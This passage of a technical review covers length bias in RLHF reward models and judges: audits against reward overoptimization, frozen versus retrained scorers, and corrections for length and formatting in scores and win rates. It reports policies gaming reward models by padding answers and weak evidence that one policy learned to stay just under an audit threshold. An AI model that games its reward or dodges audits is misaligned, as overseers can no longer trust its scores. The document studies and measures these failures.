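Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the share audited. One likely reason is that with rare audits, a few very large fines dominate the updates and make learning erratic. Rare audits halved the capture index but hardly changed the win rate, which shows why a gold score used in training is a poor judge.

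Targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. They gave the best result short of training on the gold score alone, but each audit was about as effective as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid audits. All the policies and training reward models in the study had only one or two billion parameters, so the best audit rate may differ for larger models.

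### Frozen and updated scorers

The reward models so far were frozen, so they did not change while the policy trained. Developers can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it learns about the new kinds of answers. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a retrained reward model, the reinforcement learning curve predicts that the gold score will increase by b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, but did not test it.

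*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compared frozen and updated scorers directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case 4,000 "expert" answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. A simple classifier learned to tell expert answers from the policy's own, and the reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer was expert. The classifier used only eight features: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length.

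The policy was a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned on the expert answers, which averaged 532 tokens. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen scorer, but ended near 648 with the updated one.

The classifier's weights help explain the growth. For adult users, its length terms alone would multiply the odds of "expert" by about ten as an answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, ignoring interactions with other features. A frozen scorer keeps giving longer answers higher scores, however long they become. If the scorer is updated, its training data includes the policy's answers, which are now the longest, and it stops using length as evidence of expertise.

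The AUC is the chance that a random expert answer scores higher than a random policy answer. A scorer that can't tell them apart gets 0.5. The updated scorer ended at about 0.54, but the frozen one fell to 0.076, so it ranked the policy's answers above the experts' about 92 percent of the time. However, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside judge, the fine-tuned policy's win rate against the original Qwen model fell from 79.0 percent before reinforcement learning to 58.1 percent after training on the frozen scorer. Training on the updated scorer raised it to 85.8 percent.

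When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and updated scorers gave almost equal win rates, 83.7 and 84.6 percent. This is good evidence that length caused most of the damage. Including length doesn't always cause the failure, though, since a frozen scorer that included it did not produce the same growth when training began from the original Qwen model.

A scorer that is updated during training is useful for training but unsuitable for ranking runs, because its scale changes as the policy changes and each run ends with a different scorer. It also has no standard for length apart from the expert answers. It kept the policy's answers near 650 tokens because the expert answers were about that long, and longer expert answers would probably have led to longer policy answers.

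### When the gold reward model favours length

All these measurements treat the gold score as the truth. Suppose a gold reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words, and a smaller reward model trained on the gold model's labels learns the same bonus. A policy that adds 300 words of padding then gains 0.6 on both scores. The capture index is 0, which normally means the whole gain is real, but the answers are no better.

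This could easily happen with gold reward models trained on human preferences, like those used by Gao and colleagues and by Coste and colleagues, because preferred answers in such datasets tend to be longer, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. A larger gold model may match the annotators' preferences more closely, including their preference for length.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their gold score favored longer answers and found that the shorter answer won 55.6 percent of the preference pairs. This makes a strong bias toward length less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the shorter answers may have been better for other reasons. The pairs also came from the starting policies, whose answers averaged a little over 200 tokens, so they are weak evidence of how the gold models score much longer answers.

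The gold models and the Gemma judges disagreed about the run trained on the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores, which is a reason for caution. The gold models scored it higher than the run without audits (1.78 to 1.67), but the Gemma judges gave it a lower win rate (61.4 percent to 66.6 percent). Its answers were also longer, averaging 728 tokens against 424. The gold models may have overrated length or another feature that the Qwen and Llama reward models also overrated, or the Gemma judges may have undervalued useful detail. Applying the double rewrite from *RATE* to these answers would help show whether length itself contributed.

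## Subtracting the effect of length from reward scores

If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a researcher can estimate how much scores rise with length and subtract that amount from each score. This requires only the score and length of each answer, so it works with any reward model. But there are several reasonable ways to make the estimate, and the choice can change which of two training runs scores higher.

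### A correction for comparing trained policies

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used a correction of this kind to compare policies trained with four methods. Their method, QRPO, trains on one answer at a time, using the share of the starting policy's answers that this answer outscores. REBEL uses the difference between two answers' scores, while DPO and SimPO use only which of two answers is better. ArmoRM supplied most of the training signals and also scored the finished policies.

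ArmoRM's developers had already adjusted it to reduce its preference for longer answers. Matrenok and colleagues found that it still favoured length in answers unlike those used for the adjustment, so they reported a length-controlled score alongside the ordinary one.

The correction starts from the reference policy, which is the policy before training. For each prompt, the researchers sample several of its answers and calculate the mean and standard deviation of their scores and lengths. They then put each answer from a trained policy on the same scale:

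normalized score = (score − reference mean score) / reference standard deviation of scores

normalized length = (length − reference mean length) / reference standard deviation of lengths

An answer with a normalized length of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the reference policy's average answer to that prompt. This step removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts and accounts for some questions needing longer answers.

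Next, the researchers fit a straight line to each trained policy's answers:

normalized score = k × normalized length + b + error

They subtract k × normalized length from each normalized score, then convert the result back to ArmoRM's original scale. In one step, this is

corrected score = score − k × normalized length × reference standard deviation of scores

The correction preserves the reference policy's mean score on each prompt, because that policy's normalized lengths average zero. The trained policy's mean changes, as intended. In normalized units it becomes b, the score the line predicts for answers of the reference policy's average length. The variance generally changes too, because subtracting the line removes the variation that length accounted for, although the paper says the correction preserves each prompt's mean and variance.

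Suppose run A has an average normalized score of 1.2 and an average normalized length of 1.5, while run B has an average score of 0.9 and an average length of 0.2, normalized the same way. The table uses the same slope for both runs.

| Slope k | Run A, corrected | Run B, corrected | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.88 | A |
| 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.85 | about equal |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | B |

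If the reference scores have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.02 on every prompt, a slope of 0.4 lowers A's score from 0.174 to 0.162 and B's from 0.168 to 0.166. B overtakes A when the slope exceeds the break-even value, which is the difference in score divided by the difference in length, or 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 0.23.

### How the correction changed the QRPO comparison

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and reported the best one for each starting policy and dataset. These are the average ArmoRM scores on held-out prompts.

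| Starting policy and dataset | Score | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | ordinary | 0.1943 | 0.1976 | 0.1937 | 0.1972 |
| | corrected | 0.1904 | 0.1975 | 0.1889 | 0.2005 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | ordinary | 0.1491 | 0.1539 | 0.1487 | 0.1504 |
| | corrected | 0.1493 | 0.1535 | 0.1488 | 0.1556 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | ordinary | 0.1901 | 0.1884 | 0.1864 | 0.1886 |
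| | corrected | 0.1898 | 0.1879 | 0.1884 | 0.1893 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | ordinary | 0.1480 | 0.1472 | 0.1457 | 0.1469 |
| | corrected | 0.1465 | 0.1478 | 0.1466 | 0.1470 |

QRPO had the highest length-corrected score in both Llama settings, though it did not have the highest ordinary score in any of the four settings. On Mistral with UltraFeedback, DPO had the highest ordinary score, but SimPO had the highest corrected score.

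The reversal on Llama with UltraFeedback is weak. QRPO's corrected lead over SimPO is 0.0021, about one standard deviation of the variation between repeated evaluations, whereas SimPO's uncorrected lead was about four standard deviations. On the other half of the held-out prompts, which was set aside for choosing between models, SimPO stayed slightly ahead after the correction, at 0.1524 to 0.1517. The result on Magpie-Air is more reliable, because QRPO's corrected lead is about six standard deviations and appears on both halves.

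Oddly, the correction raised QRPO's score in both Llama settings. Subtracting a length effect normally raises a policy's average only if its answers are long and longer answers score lower, or if its answers are short and longer answers score higher. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusting for length lowered the UltraFeedback policy's win rate from 65.6 to 49.8 percent, which suggests that its answers were long. If they were also long on the UltraFeedback prompts, its longer answers must have scored lower. In that case, the correction credited the policy with the score it would supposedly have earned by writing less, even though its users would get the long answers.

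This credit can be large. Another QRPO run on Magpie-Air went from an ordinary score of 0.1790, well below the best Llama run from any of the four methods, to a corrected score of 0.1994, above the best runs from the other three. A change that large depends heavily on the line being accurate at lengths the policy may rarely have produced.

### Choosing the slope

Matrenok and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each run, which allows the effect of length on the reward score to differ between policies. But two runs with the same average score and length can then receive different corrected scores. If A's slope were 0.1, its corrected score would be 1.05, and a third run with A's averages but a slope of 0.4 would get 0.60.

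A separate slope is also unreliable when a policy lengthens all its answers by about the same amount, because there is then little variation in length from which to estimate the slope. Suppose the regression uses 1,000 answers whose normalized scores typically fall 1 point from the line. The slope's standard error is about 0.03 if normalized lengths have a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.3 if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. For a run with an average normalized length of 1.5, the larger error makes the corrected score uncertain by almost 0.5, which is more than the gap between A and B.

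Fitting one slope to both runs avoids the first problem and reduces the second:

normalized score = k × normalized length + b(run) + error

The difference between the two values of b is the estimated gap at equal length. Each run needs its own b, since otherwise the slope would include real differences in quality. In the example, a line through the two runs' averages would have a slope of 0.3 / 1.3, the break-even slope, so the corrected scores would be equal whatever caused A's lead. Using a joint slope assumes that extra words change the reward score by the same amount in both runs. This is doubtful when one run has trained on the judge, because that run may have learned to add text that the judge overrates.

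A researcher could also estimate the slope from several of the reference policy's answers to each prompt. Training can't affect this slope, and it is the same for every run. However, it may not apply to the answers being compared. If the reference lengths are normally distributed, a normalized length of 1.5 is longer than 93 percent of them, so many of run A's answers are in a range with few reference answers for estimating the slope. A reference policy's longest answers may also ramble, while a trained policy's may be full of lists. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that a reward model's measured reliance on length depends on the answers used to measure it.

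Each of these slopes can be wrong, so it helps to also report the break-even slope. If the three methods gave 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, run B would be ahead at equal length under all three. If they gave 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the scores would not show which run was better.

### When better answers need more words

All three estimates count useful detail as an effect of length. Suppose the slope of 0.4 consists of 0.3 for the information that longer answers contain and 0.1 for length itself. Subtracting only the 0.1 leaves A ahead, 1.05 to 0.88. Subtracting the whole 0.4 puts B ahead, because it also removes the credit A earned for being more informative. This is *overcorrection*, a length adjustment that removes credit for real quality or makes a judge favour short answers.

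Subtraction can also remove too little. If the longest answers in the data ramble, their lower quality may offset most of the bonus for length. For example, if the bonus is 0.4 and lower quality reduces the score by 0.3, the slope is only 0.1. A policy that writes long, well-organized answers would then keep most of its undeserved bonus after the subtraction.

The regression can't separate these parts. A slope estimated from double rewrites like those of Reber and colleagues would be closer to 0.1 than to 0.4 if the rewriter neither added nor removed much content.

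### One curve for all prompts

Huang and colleagues developed a correction that needs no reference policy. They treat each score as a sum:

score = quality + bonus(length)

The method assumes that average quality is the same for answers of every length. If so, the average score at a given length measures the bonus for that length, up to a constant, and subtracting that average from an answer's score leaves its quality. This assumption is strong, and it fails whenever longer answers tend to be better.

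To estimate the length bonus for an answer, the method takes the answers closest to it in length, usually a third of the dataset. It fits a straight line to their scores, giving the closest answers the most weight, and uses the line's value at the answer's own length as the estimate. It then repeats the fit three times, reducing the weight of answers with unusually high or low scores. Because the line differs from one length to the next, the estimates can follow a curve. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

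On RewardBench, the curve raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points, with changes ranging from −1 to +9. The average gain was 3.11 points when the researchers first subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character from the reward scores. The fixed penalty alone raised accuracy by 2.18 points, or by 2.75 when they first put the models' scores on a common scale, so most of the improvement didn't require a curve.

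The shorter answer is the correct one in 60 percent of RewardBench's pairs, and in 90 percent of those in its hardest chat category, so a length correction could raise accuracy even if it made reward models unfairly favour short answers. Huang and colleagues got their largest average gain from the curve alone, 3.14 points, by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus. They added this multiplier for sets of prompts where quality does depend on length, but choosing its value requires knowing how strong that dependence is.

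They also used the curve to correct for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, which gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this is because length and formatting overlap, which the method doesn't take into account.

### Effects on rankings and training

The AlpacaEval experiment is closer to comparing training runs, because the reward models ranked whole language models. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to score answers from 184 language models to the same 805 prompts. They compared each resulting ranking with two versions of Chatbot Arena's August 2024 ranking, one based on unadjusted human votes and one that Arena's researchers had adjusted for length. The table gives the rank correlations before and after the curve correction.

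| Reward model | Ordinary Arena ranking | Length-adjusted Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 0.906 to 0.951 | 0.869 to 0.961 |
| GRM-sftreg | 0.910 to 0.939 | 0.874 to 0.961 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 0.874 to 0.898 | 0.831 to 0.921 |
| GRM-distill | 0.911 to 0.933 | 0.872 to 0.957 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.839 to 0.854 | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.871 to 0.882 | 0.835 to 0.908 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.905 to 0.882 | 0.898 to 0.907 |
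| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0.868 to 0.822 | 0.843 to 0.868 |

Agreement with the length-adjusted ranking rose for all eight reward models, but this is partly because a similar regression had removed length from that ranking too. Agreement with the ordinary ranking rose for six and fell for two. Voters may favour long answers, so the falls don't prove that the correction made those two models worse.

In a more direct test, the researchers told five language models to answer normally, concisely or at length, and measured how much each model's win rate changed with the instruction. The correction reduced this measure from 21–38 percent to 9–12 percent across the eight reward models. This made the rankings much harder to influence by asking a model to write more.

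The fixed penalty was less dependable. It had almost no effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores run into the hundreds, and it cut InternLM2-7B's agreement with the ordinary Arena ranking from 0.905 to 0.641. The effect of a per-character penalty depends on the scale of the scores, which is a good reason to normalize them first.

Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, with two starting policies and two reward models. In all four combinations, average performance on eight standard benchmarks fell less after training with the curve correction than after training on ordinary scores. For example, with Llama 3 and FsfairX, the average was 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on ordinary scores and 61.9 after training on corrected ones. Answers averaged 2,404 characters after training on ordinary scores and 1,867 after training on corrected ones.

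### A bonus that levels off

A straight line fits poorly if the bonus for length shrinks as answers get longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested this with FiMi-RM, a method that corrects the reward model during training rather than adjusting the finished scores.

They first train an ordinary reward model. Next, they train a small network to predict its scores from length alone, which gives them a curve. In the last stage, they switch between the two networks every eight steps. The small network keeps updating its curve, while the reward model minimizes

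Bradley-Terry loss + | correlation of r with the small network's prediction |

The second term penalizes the reward model for giving scores that length alone could predict.

The curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly. The bend may partly reflect quality, since the first 100 tokens of a chat answer probably contain most of what the user needs.

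Even if the whole curve is bias, a correction based on one slope can be wrong because the curve bends. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and training lengthens a policy's answers from about 80 tokens to about 300. The extra length then raises the score by 0.2 points. A line fitted to the starting policy's answers would have a slope of 0.01 and subtract 2.2 points, while a line fitted to the trained policy's answers would be flat and subtract nothing.

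FiMi-RM made accuracy on held-out preference pairs less dependent on which answer was longer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, so the models gained about as much on one group of pairs as they lost on the other. When they chose the best of eight answers, the average length of the chosen answer fell from 148 to 125 tokens with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma. With GPT-4 as the judge, the FiMi-RM choices' win rates against a common baseline were two to three points higher. This suggests the shorter choices were at least as good, particularly since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

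### Testing the correction within prompts

Huang and colleagues' curve and FiMi-RM's correlation term both combine answers to different prompts, so their estimates of how length affects reward within a prompt can be wrong. In the invented example about the capital of Australia and vaccines, every 20 extra words raised the score by one point within each prompt, but a straight line fitted to all six answers slopes downward by 0.02 points per word. Subtracting that line would increase the reward for 20 extra words from 1 point to 1.4.

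Lamparth and colleagues looked for this problem in real data by testing the curve correction on five reward models, four recent leading ones and an older DeBERTa model. A Llama model with one billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the curve on some prompts and tested it on others. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but it did not work as measured by the within-prompt correlations.

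| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

After the correction, all four leading reward models had negative correlations between length and score on AlpacaEval, although one had a negative correlation beforehand. A negative correlation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a one-billion-parameter model may well ramble in its longer answers. But on GSM8K the correction moved the four models' correlations in the opposite direction, so its effect must depend partly on the mix of prompts. Hard mathematics problems probably lead to long solutions with low scores,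 as in the vaccine example, while answers to AlpacaEval prompts that call for length may tend to receive high scores.

The effect on the chosen answers was smaller. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of the 64 answers before and after the correction. On AlpacaEval, the corrected choices had length-controlled win rates of 48.2 to 51.2 percent against the uncorrected ones. Two reward models did worse after the correction and two did slightly better. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 model and changed by less than one point for the others.

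One of the authors, Daniel Fein, also led the work on a rival method that the paper tests, which removes a length direction inside the network. That method did better overall, but its worst result, a win rate of 46.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B-RB2, was lower than the curve correction's 48.7. The researchers ran the curve correction with its standard settings, although Huang and colleagues suggest that users might tune it for each reward model. Tuning could improve the results, but the multiplier only changes how much of the curve to subtract, which doesn't help when the curve slopes the wrong way for comparisons within a prompt.

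A better remedy would be to collect several answers per prompt and subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. The normalization in QRPO does something similar with the reference policy's averages, but it doesn't go quite as far, because the line is then fitted to a trained policy's answers to many different prompts. Some prompts leave more room for improvement than others, and if a policy writes both longer and better answers to those, the slope will still include some of that improvement as an effect of length.

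## Controlling for length in win rates

A judge that compares two answers picks a winner without scoring either one, so researchers can't subtract a length effect from a score. Instead, they fit a regression that predicts which answer wins, using the difference in length as one input. They then calculate how often each model would win if that difference were zero. The main alternative is to compare answers of similar length.

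### An early adjustment for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train policies to summarize Reddit posts. They hired people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries written by the people who posted them. To limit the effect of length, the team kept only posts whose reference summary had 24 to 48 tokens, but the policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references.

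The team therefore fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, with two inputs: which policies wrote the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

P(A's summary beats B's) = σ( a(A) − a(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one strength a for each policy and an extra term for length. When the summaries are equally long, the ratio of their lengths is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so σ(a(A) − a(B)) estimates the preference at equal length.

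People preferred summaries from the largest reinforcement learning policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the references about 70 percent of the time, or about 65 percent at equal length. Length also explained about a third of this policy's lead over one of the same size that had only learned to imitate the references. In a plot of preference against summary length, the reinforcement learning policy was ahead of the imitating one at every length.

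The same policies also summarized news articles, and people rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Here the team fitted a separate straight line to each policy's ratings.

| Policy (6.7 billion parameters) | Average length in characters | Average rating | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The gap in rating is 0.84. If the reinforcement learning policy had written 127 characters, its line predicts a rating of 4.83, which would reduce the gap to 0.42. If the imitating policy had written 175 characters, its line predicts a rating of 4.59, which would reduce the gap to 0.66. So when length affects two policies differently, the gap at equal length depends on the length. The Reddit regression gives a single gap only because it assumes that length has the same effect for every policy.

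### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, their regression is

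P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx )

- θm − θb is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model.
- γx measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψm − ψb how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

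Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The difficulty term is meant to make the other estimates more precise. Dubois and colleagues estimate γx once from all the models on the leaderboard and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' results.

Setting d to zero removes the length term:

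length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) × γx )

Suppose the difference in strength is −0.2, φ is 0.6, and the difficulty term is zero. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ 0.46, and the predicted chance of winning is 56 percent. Without that term it is 45 percent, so the model is no longer favored to beat the baseline.

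To see how easily a developer could manipulate the benchmark, the team told models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how the correction changed each win rate.

| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 41.9 | 50.0 to 50.0 | 64.3 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 23.0 | 18.3 to 23.7 | 24.6 to 23.2 |
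| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 to 21.6 | 15.8 to 30.2 | 23.2 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 18.2 | 15.7 to 25.3 | 24.4 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 15.8 | 9.2 to 19.3 | 12.8 to 22.0 |

The variation across the three instructions fell from 25 to 10 percent of the models' average win rates. The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the other three models in the table, much of the relative improvement comes from their higher win rates after the correction. The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the older GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5. These remaining gaps may be a length bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers may have been better.

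The correction also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence that this increase is more than chance is moderate (p = 0.07). Proprietary models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. Several open models trained on preferences fell, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

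The length correction can itself be manipulated. The team took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut them to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the altered data, short answers always lost and answers of equal length usually won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent, but the corrected rate was 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model itself. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent and hardly changed the results for models whose answers had not been manipulated.

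Win rates from newer judges still need some correction for length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher among answers to the same question, after controlling for which model wrote it.

### Adding headings, lists and bold text

Long answers also tend to have more formatting, so a regression with only a length term can credit length with the effect of a list, or the reverse. *Style control* adds a term for each formatting feature:

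P(A beats B) = σ( β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The β values are the models' strengths. The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients measure how much each difference affects the verdict. Setting all four differences to zero compares the models as if their answers matched in style.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this to Chatbot Arena's human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024). GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard of human preferences that also controls for style.

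Arena-Hard uses the same method for an LLM judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested it by instructing three models to give as much detail, or use as much formatting, as possible.

| Model | Instruction | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| | more detail | 80.0 | 71.2 |
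| | more formatting | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| | more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| | more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| | more detail | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| | more formatting | 22.0 | 27.9 |

Asking for detail raised every model's ordinary score but lowered its style-controlled score. The paper concludes that developers can't raise the controlled score by manipulating length or formatting, which held for the instructions tested. But the correction more than cancelled the advantage. Extra formatting barely changed Llama's ordinary score but lowered its style-controlled score by almost 7 points. Perhaps the formatting made the answers worse, and a bonus for style hid this in the ordinary score. Or the regression may have overcorrected by subtracting a bonus that the judge never gave to this kind of formatting.

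Style control raised Arena-Hard's rank correlation with human preferences from 0.949 to 0.986. The human ranking was also style-controlled, so part of the increase is to be expected. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' test of corrected reward scores, which used length-adjusted rankings. Arena-Hard without style control had a correlation of 0.932 with the ordinary human ranking of 20 leading models, and length-controlled AlpacaEval had 0.919. The AlpacaEval figure is lower than the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported, probably because strong models are harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones.

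### Comparing answers of matched length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* uses matching instead of regression to control for length. It first divides quality into desirability and information mass, the part that depends on length. It measures information mass as conditional entropy, roughly the amount of content in an answer that the prompt doesn't already determine.

They tested each part by changing the instructions to GPT-4 and having GPT-4 compare the results with its ordinary answers. To test desirability, they tried to hold information mass constant. Biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers won much less than half the time, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16 percent of comparisons and the detailed ones 66 percent.

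The most useful test for length bias was to repeat the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50 percent. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, so GPT-4 evidently doesn't favor every kind of extra text. But both kinds of padding were crude, and entropy rose steadily with word count in the ordinary answers, so the experiments can't distinguish a preference for information from a preference for well-written filler.

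The researchers then built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every prompt, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same range. Twenty-five people also voted on some of the comparisons. "Enhanced" in the table refers to an instruction that asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

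| GPT-4's instruction | Ordinary: GPT-4 judge | Ordinary: people | Regression | Matched: GPT-4 judge | Matched: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The paper treats the gap between the regression's 35.2 percent and the people's 10.8 percent as evidence that length-controlled AlpacaEval is unreliable. This isn't a fair test, because the people compared answers of different lengths, while the regression is meant to estimate what would happen at equal length. The people's votes on length-matched answers are a better standard, and the regression was off from those by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. GPT-4's verdicts on matched answers were closer, within about a point each time, though GPT-4 had the advantage of judging the same pairs of answers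 as the people.

Matching responses in wide length bands doesn't fully equalize length. The references in the lowest band averaged 146 words, and a concise answer of 40 words would fall in the same band. This may be why the concise answers won less than 30 percent of the time against short references from the same model.

The paper also applied its method to models trained with DPO. The training lengthened the answers of three Tulu 2 models by about 80 words and raised their win rates less on AdapAlpaca than on AlpacaEval.

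| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 points | 3.20 points | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points | 84% |

These figures suggest that most of the improvement wasn't due to length, but they don't compare the models before and after DPO at equal length. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 184 words before training and 267 after, so many of them moved into a higher length band and were compared with a different, longer reference answer. Similarly, if one run's answers are 150 words long and another's are 500, their AdapAlpaca win rates are measured against different references. Comparing the two runs' answers directly, on prompts where their lengths are close, avoids this problem.

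### What each method needs

Regression works only if its formula describes the effect of length correctly, and the formulas above measure differences in length in different ways. The table shows each formula's value for two comparisons, taking s in the AlpacaEval formula to be 200 words.

| Lengths in words | Stiennon and colleagues (log ratio) | AlpacaEval (tanh) | Arena-Hard (difference / sum) |
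|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 and 1,800 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

AlpacaEval's formula gives both differences the same weight, while the other two count the first as more than six times larger. Li and colleagues chose proportional differences because doubling a short answer is a bigger change than slightly extending a long one. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds any formula hard to justify in advance, so it groups answers into bins and smooths the results instead.

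Matching doesn't require choosing a formula, but it usually discards data. It keeps only the prompts on which the two answers have similar lengths, and these may not be typical. AdapAlpaca keeps every prompt by generating new references, but the result depends on how well GPT-4 writes to a word limit. Regression uses all the data but needs a fair amount of it, about 400 items per comparison according to *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026).

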